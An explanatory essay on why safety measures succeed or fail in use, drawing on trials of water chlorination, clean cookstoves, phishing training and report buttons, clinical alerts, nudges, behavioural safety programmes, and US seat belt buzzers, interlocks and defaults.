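Tablets delivered a higher dose than the machine, and the storage container may have kept clean water from being contaminated again. Stored water in the tablet homes was more often free of coliforms, a broader group of bacteria (66 per cent of samples against 42 per cent). Tablets can therefore work better than the machine when people use them. Earlier projects in Dhaka had done much worse than this one, with fewer than 30 per cent of households using free filters or tablets even within the first three months.

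Two chlorinator compounds withdrew before they received any chlorinated water. One insisted on having the storage containers that the tablet homes had received. In the other, the landlord objected to the taste, although nobody had added chlorine yet. Pickering and colleagues left both compounds out of their main results. If they had counted them as unprotected, the chlorinator's figure would have been about 60 per cent, assuming compounds of similar size. An average of 19 households shared each pump, so one landlord's decision could protect all of them or none.

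### Who keeps the chlorinators running

The automatic chlorinator required no change in behaviour from tenants, but staff had to refill it with chlorine at least once a week and flush out clogged parts. Its dosing was unreliable for the first few months, until the team found that air was probably leaking in and adjusted every unit. At one compound, a new city pipe raised the water pressure so much that water flowed from the handpump without pumping. The device relied on suction from the pump strokes, so it stopped working.

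Automatic chlorination can make people healthier. *Passive In-Line Chlorination for Drinking Water Disinfection* (Lindmark, Cherukumilli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 evaluations of such devices and found one randomised trial that measured illness, also in urban Bangladesh. Over 14 months, children under five whose taps had automatic chlorinators had 23 per cent less diarrhoea than children whose taps dispensed vitamin C instead. Because families did not know which they were getting, parents' hopes for the device are unlikely to have biased their reports of illness. Two charities reported larger reductions in Nicaragua, of 49 and 61 per cent, but they compared clinic records before and after installation, or between communities with and without the devices, so other differences between those years and places could explain part of the change.

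The review also includes failures. In Haiti, chlorinators that aid agencies had installed after a disaster were all in disrepair within two years, and none of the water samples contained chlorine. An automatic device that doses badly can also do less good than a manual one that people like. In Uganda, one hand-operated dispenser performed as well as or better than five of the six automatic devices, although its use varied from 5 to 87 per cent.

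*Performance of Community Water Board-Managed Passive In-Line Chlorinators* (Lindmark, Meier and colleagues, 2023) covers the longest record, from 359 mostly rural communities in Honduras with about 110,000 people between 2013 and 2021. Elected local water boards ran the chlorinators and bought the tablets. Technicians from a charity, EOS International, aimed to visit each community every month to test the water, fix faults and train the boards. Of the samples they took, 77 per cent contained enough chlorine to meet WHO's minimum.

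Whenever technicians found no chlorine, they recorded the reason. Technical problems, such as a broken chlorinator or a lack of flowing water, accounted for 26 per cent of these lapses. Water boards caused at least half, because they occasionally forgot to replace the tablets (24 per cent), habitually forgot (15 per cent) or had not bought any (11 per cent). Some lapses may have been deliberate. There were anecdotal reports of boards stopping the chlorine when people needed a lot of water to wash coffee beans, and many coffee farmers think chlorine harms the crop.

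Communities that received more visits tended to have better-chlorinated water. This correlation may partly reflect experience, because older systems had both more visits and more chlorine, but it still fits the contrast between Honduras and Haiti. A few officials are easier to remind, train and supply than thousands of households, but when they forget, everyone on the system loses protection at once, usually without knowing it.

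### Why people stop

Use usually starts to fade because the new stove or water treatment takes a little extra effort every day. The old stove costs nothing and the cook already knows how to manage it. A new one that needs regular cleaning and carefully placed pots has to be worth that trouble at each meal. Adding a tablet to drinking water is also a chore that did not exist before. Some households found the new stove unsuitable from the start. Of the Orissa households that turned it down in the first year, about 28 per cent said it was inconvenient, because they lacked space or it did not suit the size of their family.

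The benefit, by contrast, is almost invisible. In Dhaka, most of the pumps were contaminated, but only 10 per cent of the mothers whom Pickering and colleagues interviewed thought untreated water made their family ill, and 89 per cent of households never treated it. A family that always uses tablets cannot see the diarrhoea it avoided. Lung and heart disease from smoke take years to develop, so a cook cannot judge a stove by how she feels this month. Of the Orissa owners who would recommend the stove, 63 per cent mentioned less smoke and 58 per cent mentioned less fuel, but only 5 per cent mentioned their own health and 1 per cent their children's.

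People therefore place a low value on these products, as their purchases show. *Up in Smoke* (2012), a summary of the Orissa trial by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations, also describes a study of more than 2,200 households in rural Bangladesh. When researchers offered two improved stoves at full price, about $6 and $11, 2 to 5 per cent of households bought one. Halving the price raised sales by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The women did not see smoke as a significant danger and wanted to spend their money on more basic needs. A household that would not pay $6 for a stove may also be unwilling to spend time cleaning a free one.

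Even people who like a new product may use it for only some tasks. Think Global Health's *Where Household Air Pollution Causes Most Harm* describes families who boil water or heat soup on gas or electricity but bake flatbreads over wood. Stove researchers call this "stove stacking", and it helps explain why families often keep using their old stove after they get a new one. Hanna and colleagues note that families in Ghana who received an improved stove still used an average of 1.4 traditional stoves, compared with 1.9 in families who had not.

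Use also falls when stoves break down. Nearly three-quarters of the first group in Orissa reported a crack in their stove at some point, and other research in India found that chimneys could clog within four or five months even in homes that reported cleaning them regularly. After each breakdown, a household must either mend the new stove or go back to the old one, and a household that places little value on the new stove will often choose the old one. Among the lottery winners without a working new stove, the share who said they were not interested rose from 7 per cent in the first year to about 26 per cent in the fourth, and the share who had destroyed their stove, presumably to make room, rose from 2 to 32 per cent.

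The households' judgement may have been sound, since the stove took more time to maintain, saved no fuel and brought no health benefit that researchers could detect with breath monitors. In a 2012 working paper, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone attributed the gap between laboratory and village results to households' "revealed low valuation" of the stoves. In their 2016 article, they still favour this explanation but accept that the trial cannot show whether the technology was inadequate or whether people made little effort because they expected it to be inadequate.

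In a theoretical paper, Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg suggest a way to separate these two explanations. Researchers would offer the product at random prices to learn how much each person values it, then compare results between people who value it highly and people who do not. If those who value it highly gain a lot, the product works and the obstacle is what other people believe about it. If they gain nothing either, persuading everyone else would be a waste of effort. Hanna and colleagues could not do this in Orissa because Gram Vikas was offering every household the same cheap stove.

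Use does not fade everywhere. In Senegal, a trial with about 227 households found that families were cooking 71 per cent of their meals on an improved stove a year after receiving it, and women reported fewer breathing and eye problems. Researchers had visited the families three times in the first seven months, which may have helped keep use up, and the trial ended after one year.

### Free gas, home delivery and constant monitoring

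In 2018 researchers began a trial that addressed nearly all of these obstacles. The Household Air Pollution Intervention Network (HAPIN) enrolled about 3,200 pregnant women in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda who cooked mainly with wood, dung or similar fuels. Half, chosen at random, received a gas stove with at least two burners and unlimited free gas until their baby's first birthday.

*Fidelity and adherence to a liquefied petroleum gas stove and fuel intervention* (Williams, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project kept the women using their gas stoves. Each home had two gas cylinders, so the cook could switch to the second while waiting for a refill of the first. Staff delivered new cylinders to the house, usually within a day or two, and made most repairs on the day somebody reported a fault. The women signed a pledge to cook only with gas. Sensors recorded the temperature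 of the old stoves every five minutes, and if a family lit one, a fieldworker asked why and suggested alternatives.

In the typical household, the sensors detected use of the old stove on only 0.4 per cent of days, and 81 per cent of households used it on less than one day a month. Such low use matters because smoke exposure does not fall in proportion to use. Earlier research suggested that families have to use the old stove for less than an hour a week before the air becomes clean enough to make a clinical difference. On that evidence, the Orissa households, which moved three or four meals a week to a clean stove, were never close to that level.

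To keep adherence this high, staff made 42,852 gas deliveries to 1,584 women, roughly one every three weeks for each woman, and 1,586 repair visits. When deliveries faltered, some women went back to their old stoves. About a quarter reported running out of gas at some point and cooking on the old stove, mostly during the first four months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In Rwanda, 67 per cent ran out at least once, and in India nobody did. The sensor results cover only the 1,095 households with enough usable data, and every family knew it was being monitored. The trial also cannot show how many would have kept cooking with gas once they had to buy it.

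The air did become cleaner. During pregnancy, 69 per cent of smoke measurements from women with gas stoves were below WHO's first interim target for fine particles, compared with 23 per cent from women who kept using wood and similar fuels.

Balakrishnan, Steenland and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure–response relationships for personal exposure to fine particulate matter*, found that babies in the gas group were hardly any heavier, averaging 2,921 grams against 2,898 grams in the other group. After adjustment the difference was 19.5 grams, with a margin of error from 10 grams lighter to 49 grams heavier, which is consistent with a small benefit or none. They also compared women by how much smoke they had breathed. An extra 74.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, roughly the gap between a fairly lightly exposed woman and a fairly heavily exposed one, was associated with a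 baby about 15 grams lighter, or half a per cent of average birthweight. So even a large reduction in smoke would probably have made little difference to birthweight.

The project's other main outcomes for infants were growth and severe pneumonia. Sivalogan, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Provision of a liquefied petroleum gas cookstove and fuel during pregnancy*, measured the babies' length from birth to 12 months and sorted them into three growth patterns. The gas group and the other group had about the same share of babies in each pattern and similar average length at one year. The trial team reported in 2024 that severe pneumonia was not significantly less common in the gas group either. In an earlier trial with 180 women in Peru, use was even more complete, with gas accounting for more than 98 per cent of cooking time. The women in the gas group were exposed to less than a third as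 much fine particle pollution as the other group, but the trial found no improvement in their blood pressure, lung function or breathing symptoms.

Several explanations are possible. The women joined HAPIN at about 15 weeks of pregnancy on average, after months of breathing smoke, and babies whose mothers got gas before the eighteenth week were slightly heavier than those whose mothers got it later. Hanna and colleagues, writing before HAPIN, suggested that smoke from neighbours' fires may keep a whole village polluted, or that very poor families may also need better food and medical care before cleaner air can help them. None of these explanations has been proved.

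HAPIN also ended at each baby's first birthday, too early to show whether gas prevents the diseases that cause most deaths from household smoke. WHO estimates that heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease and lung cancer account for about four-fifths of these deaths. These diseases develop over many years, so gas could still prevent many of the deaths even though the trial could not show it.

The result also suggests that the households were less to blame for the Orissa failure. Poor upkeep and irregular use are good explanations for why the mud stoves reduced smoke so little. But HAPIN's families cooked almost exclusively with gas, which is much cleaner than wood in a mud stove, and their babies were not measurably healthier. Better adherence in Orissa would probably have cleaned the air somewhat, but it would have required many more visits and repairs and might still have left infants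 no healthier. Spending on adherence makes more sense for chlorine, since the Bangladeshi trial showed that children get less diarrhoea when their water is reliably treated.

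## What training, warnings and reminders achieve

Families in Dhaka used far fewer chlorine tablets once the promoter stopped visiting. Few organisations can afford to send a visitor to everyone they want to protect, so most rely on something cheaper, such as a course, an on-screen warning or a letter. Computer security provides some of the best evidence on how well these work, because an employer can send the same test to thousands of people and record who fails.

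Many employers test their staff, usually with fake phishing emails. Real phishing emails pose as messages from a trusted sender to get people to click a harmful link or hand over a password. Anyone who clicks the link in a fake one lands on a web page that explains the mistake. Security specialists call this "embedded training", and selling it is now a multi-billion-dollar business.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

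Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. In each of eight months in 2023, every employee received one of ten deceptive emails. A randomly chosen fifth of the staff, the control group, saw only an error page if they clicked. The others who clicked saw one of four kinds of training: a page of general tips, an interactive lesson with questions, or a version of either that explained the email that had fooled them.

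Across the ten emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for differences between emails, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the differences in click rates between emails.

| Subject of the deceptive email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of the four trained groups |
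|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Click rates for the easiest and hardest emails to spot differed by 29 percentage points, about seventeen times the average effect of training. No kind of training was consistently best. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. Staff also had to take an annual online security course, but those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year before.

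The effect was small partly because the training reached so few people. Only those who clicked saw it, typically about 10 per cent of staff each month. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and only 24 per cent ended with the employee marking the lesson as complete. In a typical month, then, only two or three in every hundred employees in the trained groups finished a lesson.

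Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were offered one but never finished it. The lesson may not be the reason, because employees decided for themselves whether to finish, and those who did may be careful people who would have clicked less anyway. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. If careful people simply finish more lessons, those who finished the static pages should also have clicked less, but they did not. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because an employee could finish a static page by scrolling down and pressing a button. Finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, so it may be a better sign of a careful person. Ho and colleagues leave the question open. Even if the benefit is real and the hospital could get everybody to finish, a 19 per cent cut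 in the odds would still leave about 26 per cent of staff clicking on the vacation email.

Records from another large research university are less encouraging. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, followed 19,341 staff through 17 fake phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email and saw the training page, 20 per cent clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the page still raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Employees who engaged with the page were more likely to repeat the mistake than those who closed it. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.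 However, the university did not assign the training at random, so these estimates depend on statistical corrections that a controlled trial would not need.

### Why earlier studies looked better

Most early research found that phishing training worked well. Ho and colleagues suggest this was because much of it took place in laboratories with volunteers, who had set time aside and sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material. In the terms used earlier, those studies measured efficacy. At UC San Diego Health, people had to fit the same kind of lesson into a day's work, and most closed it.

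Other studies followed real employees without a control group and checked whether fewer people clicked over time. An organisation that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall from about 31 to 2 per cent even if nobody had learned anything. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year and reported that continuous training halved successful attacks within six months. The training may have helped, but the drop could also have come from changes in the emails or the workforce.

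A large trial with a control group had already cast doubt on embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of a company whose businesses include logistics and finance. Each participant received eight fake phishing emails. Half went to a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half did not. The half with training went on to make 2,730 dangerous mistakes, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

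In a follow-up questionnaire, 43 per cent of the respondents who remembered the training page said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40 per cent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. This looks like risk compensation, which Hanna and colleagues tested for among the Orissa cooks and did not find. It is only a possible explanation, because the questionnaire cannot show that the people who felt safer were the ones who clicked more. Together, the two big trials suggest that the effect of embedded training is somewhere between slight harm and slight benefit.

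A smaller trial helps explain where the slight benefit comes from. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees. Some of those who fell for one got a lesson, and others got only a notice warning of consequences if they kept failing. Both groups improved compared with a control group, and the notice worked at least as well as the lesson. In interviews, even the employees who fell for the most emails said they learned nothing new from the lessons. Making lessons compulsory for these employees did not significantly improve their results, and rewards for reporting suspicious emails did not help either. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing because they are not paying attention, and that the useful part of training is the reminder. A six-week trial cannot show how long a reminder's effect lasts,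 but employers who rely on reminders will presumably have to keep sending them.

Given these results, UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends spending the money on technical measures instead. One is a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website, so it won't do so on a fake page even if the page has fooled the employee.

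### Warnings that appear too often

The 15-month trial also tested warnings. For some participants, the company's email program placed a notice above each fake email saying the email looked suspicious. Participants without the notice made 2,994 dangerous mistakes, compared with 998 for those who saw a short notice and 893 for those who saw a longer one that listed the reasons for suspicion. The extra detail made no significant difference. Either notice prevented about two-thirds of the mistakes, far more than any training did. But each person saw the warning at most eight times in 15 months, and it was right every time.

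When doctors prescribe a drug or open a patient's record, software may warn them about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, or remind them that a vaccination is due. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers three and a half years of such messages to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. The same clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted fewer than 1 per cent.

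Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why people stop responding to messages. One is overload, in which a person receives so many messages, most of them useless, that they cannot pick out the few that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to even a useful message as it becomes familiar.

The evidence suggested that clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they were overloaded with them. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. If that relationship holds steadily, three extra reminders per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats.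 Clinicians who had dismissed a drug alert once dismissed its repeats 99.9 per cent of the time.

By contrast, clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders showed no clear pattern of decline as they got used to them. Six is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks, so familiarity probably does some harm too. Ancker and colleagues' study was also observational, and many of the dismissals were medically justified. Still, the findings suggest that designers of warning systems should first remove the warnings that are usually wrong. The same problem arises when users are asked to approve an AI system's actions one by one.

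What the warning requires of its reader also matters. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital flagged as inappropriate in 2024. The software had three levels of response:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
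|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or write down a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and doctors may agree more readily with the rules behind the strictest one, so the table overstates or understates the effect of the levels by an unknown amount. Even so, the kind of prescription is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1 and 97 per cent. Doctors could also get past the middle level easily. Where they gave a reason, 97 per cent of the prescriptions went through. If a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the reason to review, but it issued the prescription anyway if they did not answer within 30 seconds.

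### How much nudges move behaviour

Governments have also tried nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, such as a clearer letter or a well-timed text message, that leave people free to choose as before. Nudges looked powerful in academic trials, and many governments set up "nudge units" to use them.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared all 126 randomised trials run by two of the largest American nudge units, which covered 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, from roughly 26 to 35 per cent. In the nudge units' government trials, the increase was 1.4 points, from roughly 17.5 to 19 per cent.

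DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the difference to publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results and leave out disappointing ones. Small trials make the bias worse. Suppose a nudge truly raises a response rate from 17.5 per cent by 1.4 points, and a researcher tests it on 200 people with another 200 for comparison. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of several points, so the result is statistically significant only if the measured gain is about 7.4 points or more. If journals take only significant results, every success they publish from trials of this size will exaggerate the benefit at least fivefold. The government figures avoid this problem if the units' records are complete. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* explains that DellaVigna and Linos assumed they were because they had access to the full list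 of trials.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of published nudge studies that had reported a moderate average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias, the average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Nudges that gave people information had no effect, and those that reminded them or helped them to follow through had almost none. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that changed the structure of the choice, for example by setting a different default. Effects varied a good deal between studies, so some nudges may work even though the average one does not.

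Telling people how others behave has been a particularly popular nudge. One British message invited people to book a health check by saying that 6 million others had already attended. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 trials of such messages with nearly 86,000 participants. It found a small improvement in health behaviour, which disappeared after the same kind of correction.

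The government trials are the better guide to what an agency should expect, because they show what happened when agencies used nudges on a large scale. A gain of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having, because a letter to a million people would persuade about 14,000 more of them to act, at little more than the cost of postage. This helps an additive safety measure but does little for a weakest-link measure, which one person who ignores the letter can undo.

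### Watching workers and watching managers

Factories, mines and oil companies often use a more intensive method called behavioural safety. A typical programme defines safe and unsafe acts, such as holding a handrail or going without ear protection. Trained observers, often fellow workers, watch for these acts and tell people what they saw.

The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives behavioural safety programmes qualified support. HSE's *Behavioural safety* reports that they can reduce unsafe acts and get managers onto the shop floor to talk to workers about safety. But it advises companies to deal with hazards through engineering and sound procedures first, and to make sure that workers and managers trust each other. HSE's *Behavioural safety approaches (behaviour modification)* reports that programmes often fail for lack of commitment, and that a failed programme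 can leave a site worse off than before. Programmes also tend to concentrate on "boots not leaks", meaning visible everyday risks rather than rare disasters.

Supporters of safe behaviour programmes often argue that unsafe acts cause most accidents, and the general manager of DuPont Australia put the share at 95 per cent. In *What are we to make of safe behaviour programs?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins replies that every accident has many causes, so the same accidents can also be traced to managers' decisions. He imagines a worker who falls down a steep staircase because he was carrying tools in both hands and could not hold the rail. The worker was avoiding a second trip because his supervisor wanted the job done quickly, and the stairs were steep because the designers had not thought about falls. A behavioural programme would tell him to hold the rail, but a better staircase would protect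 everybody who used it.

Hopkins adds that observers miss the most dangerous behaviour because they can count only acts that are common and easy to see. Workers often take their worst risks when a machine jams and they hurry to restart it. In 1998, workers at the Longford gas plant near Melbourne set off an explosion while trying to restart a pump. Neither they nor the plant manager knew this was dangerous, so an observer would not have noticed anything wrong. In other disasters the front-line workers did nothing unsafe. Eleven men died in the Moura mine in Queensland in 1994 because managers kept sending crews underground although they knew the mine was approaching a dangerous state.

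Hopkins concludes that managers' behaviour matters most and that observation works best when workers appraise their managers. Shell's British exploration business tried this by asking staff to rate senior managers' commitment to safety, and some managers agreed to change how they worked. Hopkins argues mainly from cases and does not measure how many accidents each group's behaviour causes. His remedy still relies on people changing their behaviour, but far fewer of them, and they have the power to buy physical fixes such as a safer staircase. He accepts that ordinary programmes sometimes reduce accidents, and says the successful ones have trust between workers and managers.

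Punishment can destroy that trust, and the people punished may only have been unlucky. Hopkins describes a thousand workers who suffer about 200 minor injuries a year. If the injuries happen purely by chance, about 16 workers will be hurt twice and one will be hurt three times. Some American companies put workers who are hurt repeatedly on a disciplinary programme that can end in dismissal. A company would first need to show that repeat injuries are more common than chance predicts.

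### The report button

One behavioural programme in the phishing research did have a lasting effect. During their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a button in the company's email program that made it easy to report suspicious messages. The reporting rate held steady throughout, and the researchers found no sign of fatigue.

Most employees reported very little. Even the group who used computers most reported only 22 per cent of the fake emails they received, and 90 per cent of all employees who reported anything did so six times or fewer. But a phishing campaign usually sends similar emails to many people, and a single report can alert the security team to all of them, so reporting is close to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot contribution. About a tenth of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign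 reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and at least one would very probably do so within the first five minutes.

The company also made reporting easy to keep up. Employees did not have to be right, because an automatic filter checked the reports first, leaving IT staff only about 1.5 emails a day to judge. Employees who received confirmation when they caught a malicious email went on to report more than those who heard back only when they were wrong. Reporting required only a few people to notice something and click a button once, whereas the training pages relied on every employee staying alert to every email indefinitely.

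Nobody has shown how many real break-ins the reporting button prevented. In the last five months of the trial, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers traced these to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails, which the company could have blocked soon after they began. An attacker who emails only one or two chosen people would probably go undetected, because there may be nobody else to report the email.

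## Defaults, interlocks and laws

The report button in the phishing trial worked because a few clicks could protect a whole company. But a seat belt protects mainly its wearer, so road safety officials need nearly everyone to wear one on every trip. Since the 1960s the United States has tried almost every kind of measure to get people to buckle up, and for much of that time observers have counted belt use from the roadside.

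### Advertising and buzzers

The US government began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968, and that year the National Safety Council, a non-profit, launched a large campaign called "Buckle Up for Safety". In 1979 only about 11 per cent of drivers wore a belt, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. In the late 1970s a car industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan, and belt use there rose by 4 or 5 percentage points.

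The best test of advertising used a cable television system that could send different messages to different homes. *A controlled study of the effect of television messages* (Robertson, Kelley and colleagues, 1974) compared drivers from homes that received seat belt messages with drivers from homes that did not, and found no significant difference in belt use. The system had 13,000 subscribers, and the messages ran in prime time as often as a major advertising campaign, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation.

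Most people already believed the advertisements. A 1985 study for carmakers found that 86 per cent of Americans thought seat belts saved lives but only 41 per cent used them, according to the Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. More personal messages may work better for a while. *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 218 young adults who did not always wear a belt. After a six-week programme of automated text messages, 41 per cent said they always wore one, compared with 20 per cent of a control group. These figures are self-reported and cover only the weeks when the messages were arriving.

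From January 1972, carmakers selling in the United States had to install either automatic crash protection or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if somebody in a front seat set off without a belt. Nearly all of them chose the buzzer. In private cars it had almost no effect, because drivers silenced it by leaving the belt buckled and tucked behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it could not retract. The sensor could not distinguish either trick from a belt in use.

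### The 1974 interlock

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, wanted automatic protection such as airbags, but carmakers resisted and the deadline kept slipping. As a stopgap, the agency required an ignition interlock in cars built after 15 August 1973. The idea came partly from the industry. Albaum reports that, according to one congressman, the White House had intervened after President Nixon met Henry Ford in 1971.

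The interlock used a sensor in the seat to detect when somebody sat down. The starter motor would then run only if the belt was buckled or pulled more than four inches out of its retractor. Because this had to happen after the person sat down, leaving the belt buckled behind the seat no longer worked. If somebody unfastened a belt during the trip, a buzzer sounded.

The table shows how many people wore belts with each of the early devices. The figures come mainly from Albaum and from *Buckling Up* (2004), the National Academies study of belt devices by the Transportation Research Board. The last row covers the short chime that replaced the interlock.

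| Device | Cars observed | Belt use in the comparison cars | Belt use with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzer and light | Rental cars | 23% (no device) | 49% or 51%, depending on the design |
| Buzzer and light | Private cars | 16% (no device) | 18% |
| Interlock | Cars in six urban areas | 28% (buzzer and light) | 59% |
| Interlock | Cars in 19 cities | 28% (buzzer and light) | 67% |
| Chime of up to eight seconds | Rental cars at Phoenix airport | 12.8% (no device) | 13.1% |

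A buzzer that doubled seat belt use in rental cars had almost no effect in private ones, probably in part because few people bother to disable a device in a car they will return in two days. When NHTSA decided to require the interlock, it had only the rental study, in which a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the device if it were in their own car.

Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, and 33 per cent said that somebody had disabled the seat belt interlock, most often by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 per cent left it connected but got round it at least some of the time by buckling the belt behind their backs, hooking it to the door handle or starting the engine without sitting on the seat. Their most common reasons were that the belt was uncomfortable or inconvenient, or that they did not need it on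 short trips. Only 31 per cent of all the drivers called the shoulder belt comfortable.

In February 1974, 64 per cent of people in the front of 1974 cars, which had seat-belt interlocks, were wearing both lap and shoulder belts. By November this had fallen to 41 per cent. Drivers learned to get around the interlocks as they got to know the car or talked to friends, and the devices broke down as the cars aged. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reports that in a different survey three years later, 29.2 per cent of drivers of 1974 cars had a belt fastened, compared with 19.8 per cent in new cars. Most of the gain had gone, although the 1974 cars still had the highest belt use of the four model years.

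### Congress and the chime

Public reaction was hostile from the start. By mid-October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters, over 98 per cent of them against the interlock. Nearly a fifth of the drivers whom Westefeld and Phillips interviewed had experienced a malfunction, most often a car that would not start even after the driver had buckled up. Members of the House of Representatives told stories of stranded motorists and argued for individual liberty, then voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement.

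The final law, which President Ford signed in October 1974, stopped NHTSA from requiring interlocks or long buzzers, or from accepting them as a way to meet its safety standard. The papers in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974) show that the law also forbade dealers and repair shops to tamper with required safety equipment, but made an exception for interlocks and belt buzzers, so a garage could legally disconnect them. The Department of Transportation worried that people would take the law as a rejection of seat belts themselves, and suggested that the president publicly urge Americans to keep wearing them.

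Cars built after February 1975 had to have a seat belt warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence behind that choice of length. NHTSA tested the chime in Phoenix with 5,429 observations of rental car drivers and found the difference of 0.3 percentage points shown in the table, far too small to distinguish from chance. The short chime nevertheless remained the legal minimum for half a century. Kidd explains in *Seat belts*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that a stronger standard takes effect only in September 2028.

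### Defaults, automatic belts and airbags

Unlike an interlock, a protective default relies on people doing nothing. The usual obstacle to a safety measure is that people do not get round to using it, but when the measure is the default, the same inertia keeps them protected.

Google's use of two-step login shows the effect of changing a default. Two-step login asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on the user's phone. Google had offered it for about seven years when one of its engineers said in 2018 that fewer than a tenth of active accounts used it. In 2021 the company began switching it on automatically for people who had already set up a suitable backup, such as a phone number, though they could switch it off. In February 2022 Google reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. The announcement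 gave no comparison with similar accounts that had not been enrolled, so some of the fall may have had other causes. The new default is much more clearly the cause of the rise in enrolment. The starting settings of an AI coding tool can likewise affect how many people use its safety measures.

Carmakers tried something similar with automatic belts. In one popular design, a motor moved the shoulder belt along a rail above the door until it lay across the occupant's chest. In a General Motors design, the belts were attached to the door and closed around the occupant when it shut. Automotive Fleet reports early NHTSA figures for the Volkswagen Rabbit, whose deluxe model had an automatic shoulder belt. There were six deaths in 1.2 billion miles in the deluxe cars and 81 deaths in 4.8 billion miles in ordinary Rabbits. At the ordinary cars' rate, the cars with automatic belts would have had about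 20 deaths. The comparison does not account for differences between the buyers of the two versions, who may have driven differently.

The automatic belt needed a release latch because people feared that it would trap them in a burning car, and the latch let drivers turn it back into a manual belt. Owners of the General Motors design almost always unlatched the belt to get out and then used it like a manual one. Even so, field studies found that more people wore it. The motorised version had a separate lap belt that occupants had to fasten themselves, and a person who forgot it could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Drivers also found the systems cumbersome and unreliable, and carmakers soon turned to airbags.

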